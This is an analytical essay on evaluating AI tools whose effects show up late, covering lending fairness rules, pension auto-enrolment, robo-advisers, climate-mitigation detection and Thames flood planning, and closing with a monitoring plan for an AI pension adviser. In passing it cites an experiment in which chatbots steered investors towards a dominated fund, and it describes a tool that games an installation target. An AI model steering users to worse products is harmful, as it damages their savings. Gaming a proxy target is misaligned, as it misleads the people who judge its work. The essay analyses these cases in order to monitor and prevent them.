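The paper is mainly about whether rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group do so in the long run. One such rule requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. Suppose that in the disadvantaged group, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, 30% have a 70% chance and 50% have a 50% chance. Lending only to the safest 20% raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. Lending to the safest half raises it by 12.75 points, so the rule helps if it increases lending to that level. But lending to everyone lowers the average by 6 points. The rule's effect therefore depends on how much it increases lending to the disadvantaged group, which depends on the other group. When the disadvantaged group is small, a lender will mostly change that group's approval rate to match the larger group's, because this costs it less profit.

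Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal approval rates led to so much lending that the average score of Black borrowers fell. Equalising approval rates only among people who would repay didn't have this effect. When a default cost ten times the profit, neither rule lowered the average. Protective rules also look better when the lender underestimates a group's ability to repay, because it then starts out lending that group too little.

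Liu and colleagues calculated this from real credit scores but did not follow real borrowers. They assumed the score changes of +75 and −150, and that a refusal has no effect. A credit score is also only a proxy for a borrower's well-being. A loan that pays for a car repair may save someone's job and be worth it even if her score later falls, while another borrower may keep up her payments by skipping meals.

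*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that does not need a known formula linking a model's predictions to their later effects. The method can work with other measures, such as a borrower's savings rate. But it still requires data on the later effect for some people, and lenders often lose track of customers once they repay.

### Automatic saving when people change jobs

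There is better long-run evidence on retirement saving, though most of it concerns automatic enrolment, which is a simpler tool than AI. Automatic enrolment puts new employees into a retirement plan unless they opt out. Like an AI adviser, it steers people towards a choice whose final outcome is decades away.

The early results of automatic enrolment were impressive, partly because of when researchers measured them. A graph in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), shows that among workers hired before automatic enrolment, about 25% had joined the plan after one month and about 80% after 20 months. A comparison at one month would therefore have counted many people who were going to join anyway as gains from automatic enrolment.

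Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine US firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Using the first year of employment, roughly as the early research had done, they estimated that saving increased by 2.6% of income. The estimate fell to 0.6% of income when they accounted for what happened later.

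If someone earning $50,000 a year saved an extra 2.6% of their salary for 40 years at a 5% annual return, the extra savings would grow to about $157,000, compared with about $36,000 for an extra 0.6%.

Several things reduced the effect:

- Employees who weren't enrolled automatically caught up by raising their own contributions.
- Many people refused the automatic increases. Early research had suggested that about 85% would accept them, but across 21 plans only 43% did so on the first date, falling to 29% by the third.
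- People who left their jobs early often lost some of their employer's contributions, which become fully theirs only after a certain time.
- When people left, they withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts.

The last two are easy to miss in a study that follows only people who stay with the same employer. In a large set of US plans with automatic features, 52% of new employees left within three years. Those who leave after a few months may never reach their first automatic increase, and those who move to a similar plan start again at its lowest contribution rate.

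Automatic enrolment still had a positive effect, but it was less than a quarter of the expected size. A shortfall that large could change whether the policy is worth its cost, or whether a government thinks it has solved the problem of low savings. A surrogate index based only on contributions would have missed the withdrawals, however many employees it covered.

The 0.6% is also partly a projection, because Choi and colleagues didn't follow people into their next jobs and instead assumed they would behave the same way at a similar employer. They also warn that nine firms may not be representative. When they assumed that more people accepted the automatic increases, as in the larger set of plans, their estimate of the two policies' combined effect rose from 0.8% to 1.1% of income. A withdrawal also isn't always a failure, since someone who uses her savings to pay rent while unemployed may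 be better off than if she couldn't touch them.

People might also save more in one account and borrow more elsewhere. In *Borrowing to Save?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022) examined this after the US Army began automatically enrolling new civilian employees. Four years after hiring, enrolment had raised total contributions by 4.1% of one year's salary, or about 1% a year. They found no significant change in credit scores or in debts other than car loans and first mortgages, though mortgage balances in foreclosure may have increased.

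The findings on debt in *Borrowing to Save?* changed a lot between drafts. According to Retirement Income Journal's *Auto-enrollment promotes debt as well as savings, study shows*, an early version found that new debt cancelled out 37% of the gain in savings on average, and 73% at the 10th percentile of income. In the 2017 draft, automatic enrolment significantly increased car loans. The published version is the best guide, but I wouldn't read its "no significant change" as proof that people didn't borrow more. In the 2017 draft, the confidence interval for the change in debts other than car loans and first mortgages ran from −0.9% to +2.7% of income, and a rise of 2.7% would offset about two-thirds of the extra contributions.

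### Robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is a program that recommends or manages a portfolio, usually by applying fixed rules to a customer's holdings and preferences. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) found that investors who had held too few different shares bought a wider range after they began using one, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Butt (2019), in a digest summary of the paper, reports that investors who were already well diversified saw no change in diversification or performance. Users also became less prone to common mistakes such as chasing recent trends and selling winning shares while holding on to losing ones.

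These results come largely from comparing the same investors before and after they adopted the tool. In slides discussing the study, An (2018) asked whether such a comparison can identify the tool's effect. Suppose an investor's yearly returns vary randomly around 6%, and people tend to try a robo-adviser after a bad year in which they earned 1%. Their returns will average 6% the following year even if the tool does nothing. People who didn't adopt the tool are also an imperfect comparison group, because adopters were more active and had more money invested, although their demographics were similar.

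The change in holdings is more convincing than the change in returns, because the number of shares an investor holds doesn't usually rise by luck. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) found similar changes at a large US robo-adviser whose customers had previously managed their own investments. These customers moved more money into index funds, invested less heavily in their home country and paid lower fees. They also held fewer separate assets, but could still have been better diversified, since one index fund can contain thousands of shares.

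Rossi and Utkus report that these changes contributed to higher Sharpe ratios. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return minus that of a safe asset, divided by the portfolio's volatility. A portfolio that beats cash by 4 percentage points a year with a volatility of 16% has a ratio of 0.25. If diversification cuts the volatility to 12% without reducing the return, the ratio rises to 0.33.

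The Sharpe ratio is a good proxy for how efficiently someone invests, but not for whether she will have enough to retire on. That also depends on how much she saves and whether she withdraws the money when she changes jobs. A robo-adviser could improve the Sharpe ratio of every account it manages without affecting the 42% that people take out when they leave an employer.

### Chatbots as financial advisers

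We can't learn much about language models from the robo-adviser results. A robo-adviser that follows fixed rules gives the same portfolio to two customers who enter the same information, but a chatbot's advice can depend on how the customer phrases the question. The chatbot's advice can also cover debts, insurance and house purchases as well as investments.

ChatGPT became available in November 2022, so even its first users have had less than four years to see the results of its financial advice. OpenAI has also replaced the underlying model several times since. The 2026 experiment in which chatbots steered investors towards a dominated fund had a comparison group without advice, but it measured only investors' choices, not what later happened to their savings and debts.

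Comparing the returns of a chatbot's customers with those of people who didn't use it could take decades to show whether its advice helps, even if a bank has many customers. If 10,000 customers each picked shares independently, and each customer's annual return had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their average return over one year would have a standard error of 0.2 points. But customers of one chatbot may receive similar advice and so do well or badly together. Suppose the gap between their average return and the market's has a standard deviation of 4 points a year, however many customers there are. If the advice lowers their returns by 1 point a year, it would take about 64 years for the average loss to be two standard errors from zero.

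The bank should therefore look first at what it can measure without waiting for the market, such as the fees customers pay, how much they hold in a single company's shares, and whether they invest while carrying high-interest credit card debt. Last year's return is much weaker evidence of whether the advice was sound.

### Harm that no single firm can see

The Army study needed credit records as well as pension records, because a pension provider can't see its members' car loans. If an AI adviser persuades people to save more than they can afford, its own records will show rising balances while another company's records show their missed payments.

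Similar tools can also cause harm when many firms use them. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only 1 in 1,000 of these applicants. If they use the same model and data, all three refuse the same 1 in 10. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so even a perfect audit of one lender couldn't detect the difference. Applicants refused by all three would also be missing from every lender's repayment records, so the lenders couldn't correct the mistake by pooling those records.

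Tests on past data can underestimate how much a trading rule will move prices if many funds later use the same rule. Suppose 50 funds each have a trading model that sells $10 million of a bond when its price falls sharply. Each fund tested the rule on data from a market where the other 49 weren't using it, and correctly found that a sale of this size lowers the price by 0.1%. If the effect grows in proportion, the 50 funds together sell $500 million and push the price down by 5%. That fall could trigger further sales by funds that have borrowed to invest.

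The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more alike, and so amplify stress in markets. This warning doesn't establish how much AI has already contributed to market falls.

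AI tools could also make markets calmer. People were copying each other's trades long before they had AI, and according to Butt's summary, robo-adviser users became less likely to chase trends. Rossi and Utkus found that investors moved into index funds, which makes their portfolios more alike, but similar holdings do little damage unless their owners all sell at once. The bigger danger is a shared rule for when to sell, and it is hard to tell from a long calm period what that rule will do in a crash.

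A regulator that can see many firms' positions can find this problem more easily than any single firm can. It could ask each firm what its model would do if prices fell by 10%, add up the planned sales and compare the total with what the market normally absorbs. The regulator can do this without waiting for a crash, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well firms predict their own behaviour, and staff may overrule the models once the firm starts losing money.

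## Climate decisions and what can be observed in time

A financial regulator can compare many firms, but a government has only one climate to observe. To find out whether its emissions cuts worked, it has to compare the real climate with a simulation of the climate without those cuts. The difference in temperature may be too small to detect for decades.

### Why emission cuts show late in temperature

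Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, so warming depends on people's total emissions to date rather than on this year's emissions. Most of the MIT students who tried the carbon bathtub task got this kind of accumulation wrong. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year, and every 1,000 billion tonnes adds 0.45°C of warming. If emissions fall by 2 billion tonnes every year instead of staying level, they halve within ten years, but the total over those years is only 110 billion tonnes lower, and the planet is only about 0.05°C cooler than it would have been. After 20 years, emissions have reached zero and the difference is still only about 0.19°C.

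Global temperature also varies naturally by around 0.2°C from year to year, which is four times the difference after ten years. In *Delayed detection of climate mitigation benefits due to climate inertia and variability*, Tebaldi and Friedlingstein (2013) used five climate models to estimate how long the effect of deep emissions cuts would stay hidden. They compared a pathway that limits warming to around 2°C by 2100 with moderate-emissions and high-emissions pathways. Each model ran every pathway three times, giving 15 runs per pathway and 225 pairs for each comparison. For each pair, they subtracted one temperature record from the other and looked for the year when the gap began to show a significant and lasting trend.

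The median wait for a difference in global average temperature was 25 years between deep emissions cuts and moderate emissions, and 27 years between deep cuts and high emissions. In the first comparison, the middle 90% of waits ranged from 2 to 57 years. Waits were longer for single regions because their temperatures vary more, with medians of 30 years for Western Asia and 44 for Antarctica.

People observing the climate as it changes would probably need longer to be sure of a trend. Tebaldi and Friedlingstein counted a trend only if it lasted until the end of the simulation, and a government in 2040 couldn't apply that test because it wouldn't have the later data.

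Samset, Fuglestvedt and Lund (2020), in *Delayed emergence of a global temperature response after emission mitigation*, got similar dates with a different test. They took smooth projections from a simple climate model, added natural variation from 32 runs of a complex one, and tested, for each year, whether the temperatures up to then differed significantly between two emissions pathways. They dated emergence to the first year when at least 66% of the simulated pairs differed significantly. The effect of deep cuts emerges in 2035 relative to high emissions, and in 2046 relative to moderate emissions. They also cite a study by Jochem Marotzke in which the world warmed faster from 2021 to 2035 than in the previous 15 years in more than a third of 100 simulations with deep cuts.

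Samset and colleagues then changed one pollutant at a time, starting in 2020, and left everything else on the moderate pathway.

| Pollutant | Year of emergence if emissions stop | Year of emergence if emissions fall 5% a year | Warming avoided by 2100 if emissions stop (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 2033 | 2044 | 1.05 |
| Methane | 2039 | 2055 | 0.19 |
| Black carbon (soot) | 2028 | 2048 | 0.09 |
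| Sulphur | 2026 | 2050 | −0.13 |

A government that judged its policies by the first visible change in temperature would draw the wrong lessons. Removing soot has a visible effect five years sooner than removing carbon dioxide but prevents less than a tenth as much warming. Removing sulphur has the earliest visible effect, but it adds warming because sulphur pollution reflects sunlight. Sulphur may still be worth removing because it also makes the air dangerous to breathe. The same chimneys often emit several of these pollutants, so few policies would change only one.

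Lanson, Pfleiderer and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in near-term temperature evolution must not obscure assessments of climate mitigation*, argue that part of the delay comes from the statistical test rather than the climate. A test on yearly temperatures has very little data at first, and they calculate that it would need about ten years to detect a difference of 0.15°C even if the whole difference appeared at once. They also think scientists who rely on the test are asking the wrong question, because methods already exist for separating human-caused warming from natural variation. Samset, Fuglestvedt and Lund (2022) replied that scientists should also consider what policymakers and the public say they need to know.

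Lanson and colleagues' approach is better for judging whether the cuts worked. But their estimates depend partly on climate models, and voters who distrust the models may still wait for a change in measured temperatures. The longer delay therefore matters for how long a policy can keep public support.

### Looking for an earlier signal

Removing some of the natural variation from the temperature record can shorten the wait. Samset, Zhou and colleagues (2022) did this using patterns in sea-surface temperature in *Earlier emergence of a temperature response to mitigation by filtering annual variability*. The raw record shows warming of 0.35°C per decade from 2011 to 2020, partly because of a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific. The filtered record shows 0.24°C per decade, in line with the long-term trend. Someone relying on the raw figure might have concluded that warming had sped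 up sharply and that climate policy was failing.

Another way to see the effect of emissions cuts sooner is to measure temperature in the stratosphere. Carbon dioxide warms the surface but cools the stratosphere, where the global average temperature varies much less from year to year. *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation* (Romanzini-Bezerra and Maycock, 2024) used three climate models to compare very deep cuts with roughly the cuts that countries had already promised. The two pathways could be told apart within 5 to 10 years in the middle and upper stratosphere, but only after at least 20 years at the surface.

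Satellites can measure this signal, and it would confirm that the atmosphere was responding as expected. But it is closer to a measure of carbon dioxide than of harm. Tebaldi and Friedlingstein found that deep emissions cuts would be detectable in the carbon dioxide concentration in about ten years, so a government wouldn't learn much more about future floods from the stratosphere than from measuring carbon dioxide at ground level.

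Machine learning may detect a signal at the surface earlier. Shmuel, Schwind and colleagues (2026), in *Climate mitigation benefits emerge within a decade*, trained decision-tree models on monthly temperature maps to distinguish simulated worlds with low emissions from those with intermediate emissions. Over land, the models could detect the difference after 9 years, give or take 6. A simpler model that used only the global average needed about 30 years. Over the land area of the four highest-emitting countries, detection took about 13 years.

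Averaging over the whole planet discards information about where warming occurs, so a shorter wait is plausible. However, the result comes from a conference abstract about simulated climates, and the method has to detect the same patterns in the real climate. The method also learns any difference between the two sets of simulations. If the low-emission simulations have less sulphur pollution, part of the early signal could be the extra warming that Samset and colleagues found, which is not a benefit of mitigation. A test with equal sulphur emissions in both sets would show how much this matters.

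Some benefits of cutting emissions arrive early, as lower risks. Ciavarella, Stott and Lowe (2017) found in *Early benefits of mitigation in risk of regional climate extremes* that emissions cuts reduce the likelihood of extremely hot seasons in many regions in under 20 years. McSweeney (2020) reports in *Emissions cuts in line with Paris Agreement would see benefits* that a pathway consistent with 1.5°C of warming makes unprecedented warming rates over the next 20 years 13 times less likely than with no mitigation. These benefits are real but may not be visible, because a decade of summers, like a decade of levee breach records, is only weak evidence about the yearly risk.

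### From spending to damage

Most climate decisions are much smaller than the choice of a global emissions pathway. Suppose a country uses an AI tool to choose 10,000 homes for subsidised heat pumps, each of which should save 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The spending affects what equipment is installed, which affects emissions, then atmospheric concentrations, temperature and finally damage.

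The government sees its spending immediately, and within months it can count the heat pumps. Neither figure shows what would have happened without the subsidy. If 40% of these households would have bought a heat pump anyway, the programme saves 12,000 tonnes a year instead of 20,000. If the other households then heat their homes more because heating costs less, and this cancels a tenth of the saving, 10,800 tonnes remain. The government counts 10,000 heat pumps in all three cases. An AI tool trained to maximise installations could make the problem worse by choosing the households most likely to buy a heat pump anyway.

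About a year after a home gets a heat pump, its energy bills can show how much its emissions have changed, ideally by comparison with similar homes still waiting for one. The change in emissions is the most useful link for judging a single policy because it is close to the climate outcome but still responds to what one programme does. The bills can miss emissions that have moved elsewhere, such as those from the factory that made the equipment.

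The effect of a single policy is too small to detect in the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide. If a country cut its emissions by 200 million tonnes a year, the concentration would rise only about 0.01 parts per million (ppm) a year more slowly, while natural variation is about 1 ppm. Concentrations are better for checking total global emissions. If many countries reported falling emissions but the concentration kept rising as fast as before, and oceans and forests were absorbing as much as usual, some of the reports would have to be wrong.

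Judging a climate policy by its effect on temperature adds decades to the wait for results. Damage also depends on factors other than climate, so flood losses can rise after a successful policy because people have built more houses near the coast. Samset and colleagues therefore recommend watching emissions, concentrations and the carbon intensity of the economy, at least for the next few decades. For a national programme, that mostly means emissions. Evaluators then have to rely on physics to link lower emissions to less warming, and that link is better established than most of those a bank's surrogate index would rely on.

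### A nudge that wore off

An early success can also fade as people get used to a tool. *Algorithmic Sustainability or Algorithmic Excess?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports two experiments on AI recommendations in a simulated online shop. In the first, 412 people chose between an environmentally friendly product and a cheaper conventional one. They chose the environmentally friendly one more often when an AI recommended it. When the recommendation referred to their preferences and history, they also felt less in control of the choice, and people who felt this way trusted the AI less.

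In the second experiment, 286 people made a series of choices. One group received AI recommendations that adapted to their earlier choices, along with a running score of how sustainable those choices had been. At first, this group's choices were more sustainable than the control group's, but the advantage shrank in later rounds while the control group's choices stayed fairly stable. People with high scores were more likely to feel that they had done their part and then to choose less sustainable products, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

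The preprint doesn't report effect sizes, the number of rounds or, most importantly, whether the AI group ended up below the control group. Suppose the control group chooses the sustainable product 50% of the time over ten rounds, and the AI group does so 70% of the time in the first five. If the AI group falls to 50% in the last five, the effect has faded, but each person has still made one extra sustainable choice on average. At 40%, half of that gain remains. The nudge reduces the total number of sustainable choices only if the AI group falls below 30%.

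The evidence for moral licensing has two problems. Only people who start with sustainable choices can switch away from them, so some switching would occur even if everyone chose at random. The AI group also saw a score that the control group didn't, and the score alone might have made people feel they had done enough. A version of the experiment with recommendations but no score would separate the effect of the score from that of the recommendations.

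Participants in the shopping experiment also chose which product to buy, not how much, so the experiment can't show whether AI recommendations would increase total consumption. In energy policy, a rebound usually means people use more of something once it becomes cheaper or more efficient, as with the warmer homes above. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025), in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, note that researchers disagree about AI's long-term effect on emissions partly because of such rebounds.

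### Signposts on the Thames

A town that builds flood defences can't wait for flood damage to show whether it chose correctly, but it can use an adaptive pathway to avoid settling the whole century's plan now. An adaptive pathway sets out several possible sequences of action, and planners switch between them as conditions change. They choose indicators in advance, called signposts, and set a level for each that triggers a change of plan. This keeps later options open while the planners learn.

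The best-known example is the Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012), which covers flood risk in London and along the Thames estuary for the rest of the century. It includes the future of the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river. According to the agency's first five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), it uses some indicators to check whether the current defences are managing the risk, and others to check whether the estuary is changing in ways the plan didn't account for. The agency reviews the indicators every five years and the plan itself every ten.

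A trigger has to come well before the defences fail, because replacing them takes so long. A simple rule is:

trigger level = highest safe level − rate of rise × (lead time + time between reviews)

Suppose a barrier is safe until the sea is 90 cm higher than when it opened. A replacement takes 30 years and the town reviews its indicators every five, so the trigger for starting work must come 35 years before the sea reaches that limit. If the sea rises 1 cm a year, the trigger is 55 cm of rise; at 1.5 cm a year, it is 37.5 cm. A town with 40 cm of rise so far would have 15 years until the trigger at the slower rate, but would already have passed it at the faster one.

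The trigger therefore depends on a forecast, even though sea level is easy to measure. If the yearly average varies randomly by about 3 cm, ten years of data give the rate of rise with a standard error of about 0.33 cm a year, which adds up to nearly 12 cm over 35 years. With 20 years of data, the 35-year error is about 4 cm. A town can protect itself by setting the trigger lower, but it will then sometimes build too early.

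The reviews of the London plan have already changed it. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*, the ten-year review, published in 2021, found that sea-level rise had accelerated in recent decades and that climate change was making defences deteriorate faster. About 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property depend on the plan.

The Environment Agency brought two deadlines forward after the first full review, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. Defences upstream of the barrier now have to be ready by 2050, 15 years earlier. The agency also has to choose the barrier's replacement by 2040 instead of 2050, and has kept all the options open until then. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* gives 2070 as the date for having the chosen option in place, which leaves 30 years to design and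 build it. In August 2026 the agency added a summary of the 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page.

The reviews have been useful, because a fixed plan from 2012 would have left the decision until 2050. But nobody will know for decades whether 2040 is early enough. The reviews also depend on an organisation that keeps measuring the same things for a century and still has the money to act when a trigger is reached.

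Sea level is an unusually trustworthy signpost because nobody can game a tide gauge. The number of Thames Barrier closures is less reliable because staff decide when to close the barrier. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) says the barrier was then nearing its 200th closure. If staff became more cautious and closed it at lower water levels, the number of closures would rise even if sea level didn't.

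### Letting an algorithm choose when to build

Planners could set triggers using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error. Feng and colleagues (2025) applied it to coastal flood defence. In this kind of problem, the algorithm trains on many simulated futures. At each step, it uses how far the sea has risen and what the town has already built to choose whether to build more. It learns which choices keep the total cost of construction and flooding low.

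A plan that can be adjusted as the sea rises can cost less on average than a fixed plan. Suppose the sea will rise either slowly or quickly, with equal probability. A low wall costs 100 and is enough if the rise is slow. Raising it later costs another 80. A fixed plan that has to work in both cases requires a high wall from the start, which costs 160. Starting with a low wall and raising it only if the sea rises quickly costs 100 + ½(80) = 140 on average, a saving of 12.5%.

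That saving depends on the simulated futures. Suppose the sea can also rise slowly for 30 years and then accelerate because an ice sheet collapses. If the training simulations never included this, the algorithm may have learned that a slow start means the low wall is enough. If the resulting flood costs 500, the adaptive plan costs 140 + 500p on average, where p is the probability of a late acceleration. The saving disappears once p reaches 4%.

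Testing the algorithm on more simulations from the same source wouldn't reveal this. A town could instead test it on sea levels from a different model, including extreme cases that experts consider unlikely. The town could also keep a simple rule, such as the trigger above, for engineers to follow whenever the sea level is outside the range in the algorithm's training data.

### Whether skill at weather is evidence about climate

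Flood planners need many simulated futures, and conventional climate models are slow and expensive to run. AI models can produce these simulations much faster, and AI weather models have a growing record of accurate forecasts. But accurate ten-day forecasts are little evidence that a model will be accurate over 50 years.

A weather forecast depends mainly on the state of the atmosphere today, while the climate in 2076 depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people emit before then. At 0.2°C per decade, the planet warms by about 0.0005°C during a ten-day forecast. A model that ignored carbon dioxide would therefore forecast the weather almost as well, but its prediction for 50 years from now would be about 1°C too low. Thousands of successful daily forecasts couldn't reveal this error, because each one covers too short a period for the warming to matter.

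Climate emulators are AI models built for longer periods. They learn to imitate a conventional climate model, so researchers usually test them against that model. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) includes a demanding version of this test, comparing when climate change becomes detectable above natural variation (the time of emergence) in the emulator and in the German climate model it imitates. Under high emissions, the emulator largely reproduced the climate model's pattern, including the late emergence of warming in the Antarctic, where temperatures vary more. Under lower emissions, changes emerged later or not at all in both models.

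This is better evidence than an accurate average, because an emulator has to get both the warming and the variation right to reproduce these dates. But it still only shows how well the emulator matches another model. Of the three conventional models that Romanzini-Bezerra and Maycock used, one eventually warms by 2.6°C when carbon dioxide doubles and another by 5.6°C. A perfect emulator of each would match its original, but the two emulators would disagree by 3°C.

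Natural variation also limits the tests, because a benchmark with only a few runs of the original model can't reliably rank two good emulators. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024) addresses this problem. Suppose the temperature in one place varies by 1°C between runs. An average of three runs then differs from the model's true average by about 0.6°C, so even a perfect emulator would seem to be off by that much. With 50 runs, the apparent error falls to about 0.14°C.

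An emulator can still help a flood planner by producing thousands of versions of the same future, which show how much bad luck a wall should allow for. But if the original model is wrong about how fast the ice melts, all those versions will have the same error.

### Simulated climate negotiations

Researchers also use AI to simulate the people who decide how much to emit. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collective decisions for a planet under pressure*, a chapter of the report by Galaz and colleagues, describes two main approaches. In RICE-N, a simulation of global climate negotiations, AI agents adapt their behaviour to maximise their own welfare. A second, higher-level algorithm searches for a negotiation protocol. One possible protocol would let countries tax imports from those that refuse to cut emissions.

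Concordia, a library for building simulations, uses language models instead. Each agent describes in words what it wants to do, and a "Game Master" interprets the description and enforces the rules of the simulated world. This allows agents to argue, promise and bluff, which is hard to express in equations. The same flexibility also lets biases from the training data into the simulation. According to the chapter, such agents can give a distorted picture of marginalised groups, and researchers often can't tell when the distortion is large enough to matter. Agents trained by reinforcement learning have a different problem, which is that their behaviour can be hard to interpret.

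The chapter cites no test of either approach against a real negotiation. A protocol that works well in simulation may do so by exploiting a quirk of the simulated countries, which would be another case of Goodhart's law. The chapter notes that older simulations also simplify human behaviour, so the new ones could still be an improvement, but measuring any improvement would require a comparison with real people.

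Past summits are a poor test of a new negotiation protocol because there have been few of them and a language model's training data probably includes their outcomes. Researchers could collect more data by having groups of people play the same negotiation game as the agents, some with the new protocol and some without. A protocol that helped the agents but not the people would be a poor candidate for a real summit. Even one that helped both might fail with governments, which answer to voters and can break an agreement years later.

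Predicting the next round of national climate pledges would test the simulation more directly. Before the round began, researchers could publish the simulation's forecast of which countries would strengthen their targets and by how much, alongside a simple forecast that every country would repeat its last change. With nearly 200 countries to compare, they could tell within a year or two whether the simulation did better. However, a simulation that predicts pledges well could still be wrong about which countries will keep them.

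## Designing the decision system

An organisation usually has to adopt or reject an AI tool before it can see the final outcome, but it can decide in advance what to watch and how to respond. Suppose a bank has 20,000 pension clients, most of them decades from retirement, and wants to offer them an AI adviser that recommends how much to save and which funds to hold.

### A plan for an AI pension adviser

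The bank first writes down the final outcome it wants to improve, such as each client's yearly retirement income after fees and tax. It then writes down how advice could change that income. The tool makes a recommendation, and the client changes her contributions or funds, which affects her fees and risk. Over the following decades, she either leaves the money invested or takes some out early. The bank should also include side effects. A client who saves more may fall behind on her car loan, and the human advisers who review the tool's recommendations may get out of practice.

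Each step then needs a signal, a trigger and an owner. Most triggers below compare clients who have the tool with a random holdout group. The figures are illustrative.

| Step | Signal | First useful reading | Trigger | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gives advice | Share of test clients steered to a fund that is worse in every market | Before launch | 1 in 200 | Head of advice |
| Client picks funds | Average yearly fee | 3 months | 0.05 points above holdout | Head of investments |
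| Client saves more | Missed payments on other debts | 1 year | 2 points above holdout | Head of risk |
| Client stays invested | Early withdrawals | 3 years | 1 point above holdout | Head of risk |
| Staff review advice | Scores on test cases without the tool | 6 months | 5 points below the score at launch | Head of training |
| Client retires | Retirement income | 5 years, for the oldest clients | 10% below holdout | Chief actuary |

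A trigger is useful only if people have agreed what to do when it goes off. For example, if fees rise by 0.05 points, the bank might switch off the fund recommendations within a week but keep the savings advice running. The owner needs the authority to do this, and shouldn't earn a bonus based on how many clients use the tool.

The right trigger level depends on how much work or disruption the response would cause. With 1,000 clients in the holdout, a trigger set at a 1-percentage-point rise in the withdrawal rate would go off about 15% of the time even if the tool had no effect, but it would detect a true rise from 10% to 12% about 85% of the time. A 2-point trigger would give a false alarm 2% of the time, but would miss that rise half the time. The bank could therefore use the 1-point trigger to start a small review, such as reading 200 withdrawal cases, and the 2-point trigger to suspend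 the tool.

Someone who audits the advice in 2045 will need to know what information the tool and the client had in 2026. For each recommendation, the bank should keep the client's data, the exact advice, the version of the tool, any change a human adviser made, and what the client chose. It should also keep a working copy of each version, because a vendor may retire the model within a year or two.

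The records are more useful if they include forecasts. Suppose the tool gives each of 1,000 clients an 80% chance of still contributing in three years. About 800 should still be contributing then, and if the clients decide independently, a count below 775 would suggest that the tool is too optimistic. The bank would learn this decades before those clients retire.

Finally, the bank decides what must stay reversible. A client usually can't undo buying an annuity or giving up a guaranteed pension, as she could a change in her monthly contribution. The option value of waiting is much higher for those choices, so the tool shouldn't make them without a human adviser's approval. The bank also needs to be able to drop the tool, which requires a contract it can end and enough staff who can still advise clients without it.

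### What a holdout of 1,000 clients can detect

Suppose that after three years the true rate of early withdrawal is 10% without the tool and 12% with it. If the bank holds out 1,000 clients and gives the tool to the other 19,000, the standard error of the measured gap is:

√(0.10 × 0.90/1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88/19,000) ≈ 0.98 percentage points

To be significant at the 5% level, the measured gap must be at least about two standard errors, or about 2 points here. The true gap is also 2 points, so the measured gap is as likely to fall below this threshold as above it, and the bank has about an even chance of detecting the difference.

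Giving the tool to more clients would hardly raise the chance of detection, because the holdout contributes about 94% of the variance. Holding out 2,000 clients raises that chance to nearly 80%, and holding out half of all clients raises it above 99%.

A significant result from the smaller holdout would also exaggerate the problem. Only measured gaps of about 2 points or more would count as significant, so those gaps would average about 2.8 points. A result that isn't significant wouldn't show that the tool is harmless. If the measured gap is 1 point, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +3 points, and the bank should report that range instead of "no effect".

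The same holdout can detect some differences much more reliably than others. The table shows the smallest difference it would detect 80% of the time, under assumptions about how much clients vary.

| Measure | Assumed variation | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fee | Standard deviation of 0.3 points | 0.03 points |
| Early withdrawals | 10% without the tool | About 3 points |
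| Retirement income | Standard deviation of 60% of the average | About 5% |

An extra fee of 0.1 percentage points a year makes a pension pot about 3% smaller after 30 years. The bank would probably not detect that loss in its clients' retirement incomes, even after 30 years, but it would easily see the difference in fees within months. This is the main reason to measure each step that leads to the outcome as well as the outcome itself.

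The bank also has to decide which clients to include in the holdout. If 1,000 of its clients will retire within five years, a simple random holdout of 1,000 clients would include only about 50 of them, enough to reliably detect a difference in retirement income only if it is 24% or more. If the bank draws 300 of the holdout clients from this group, the smallest difference it can reliably detect falls to about 12%. Five years of advice is unlikely to reduce income by that much, so the early comparison would detect only unusually severe harm. It also can't show how 30 years of advice would affect someone who is 35 now.

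Clients without the bank's tool may still use a public chatbot. If a quarter of the holdout gets similar advice elsewhere, with the same effect, the gap in withdrawals shrinks from 2 points to 1.5, and the chance of detecting it falls to about 30%. Couples who share their finances should be in the same group, because otherwise one partner's advice will reach the other.

Human advisers can also apply what they learn from the tool to clients who don't have it. Assigning whole branches to use the tool or not would reduce this, but clients of the same branch tend to resemble each other. With 50 holdout clients per branch and a correlation of 0.02 between clients of the same branch, 1,000 clients provide only about as much information as 500 independent ones.

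### Withholding help and ending the holdout early

Withholding the tool from some clients is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether it helps. If the tool raises early withdrawals by 2 percentage points, giving it to all 20,000 clients causes 400 extra withdrawals and leaves no comparison group for detecting them. If it lowers early withdrawals by 2 percentage points, withholding it from 1,000 clients leads to 20 withdrawals that it would have prevented.

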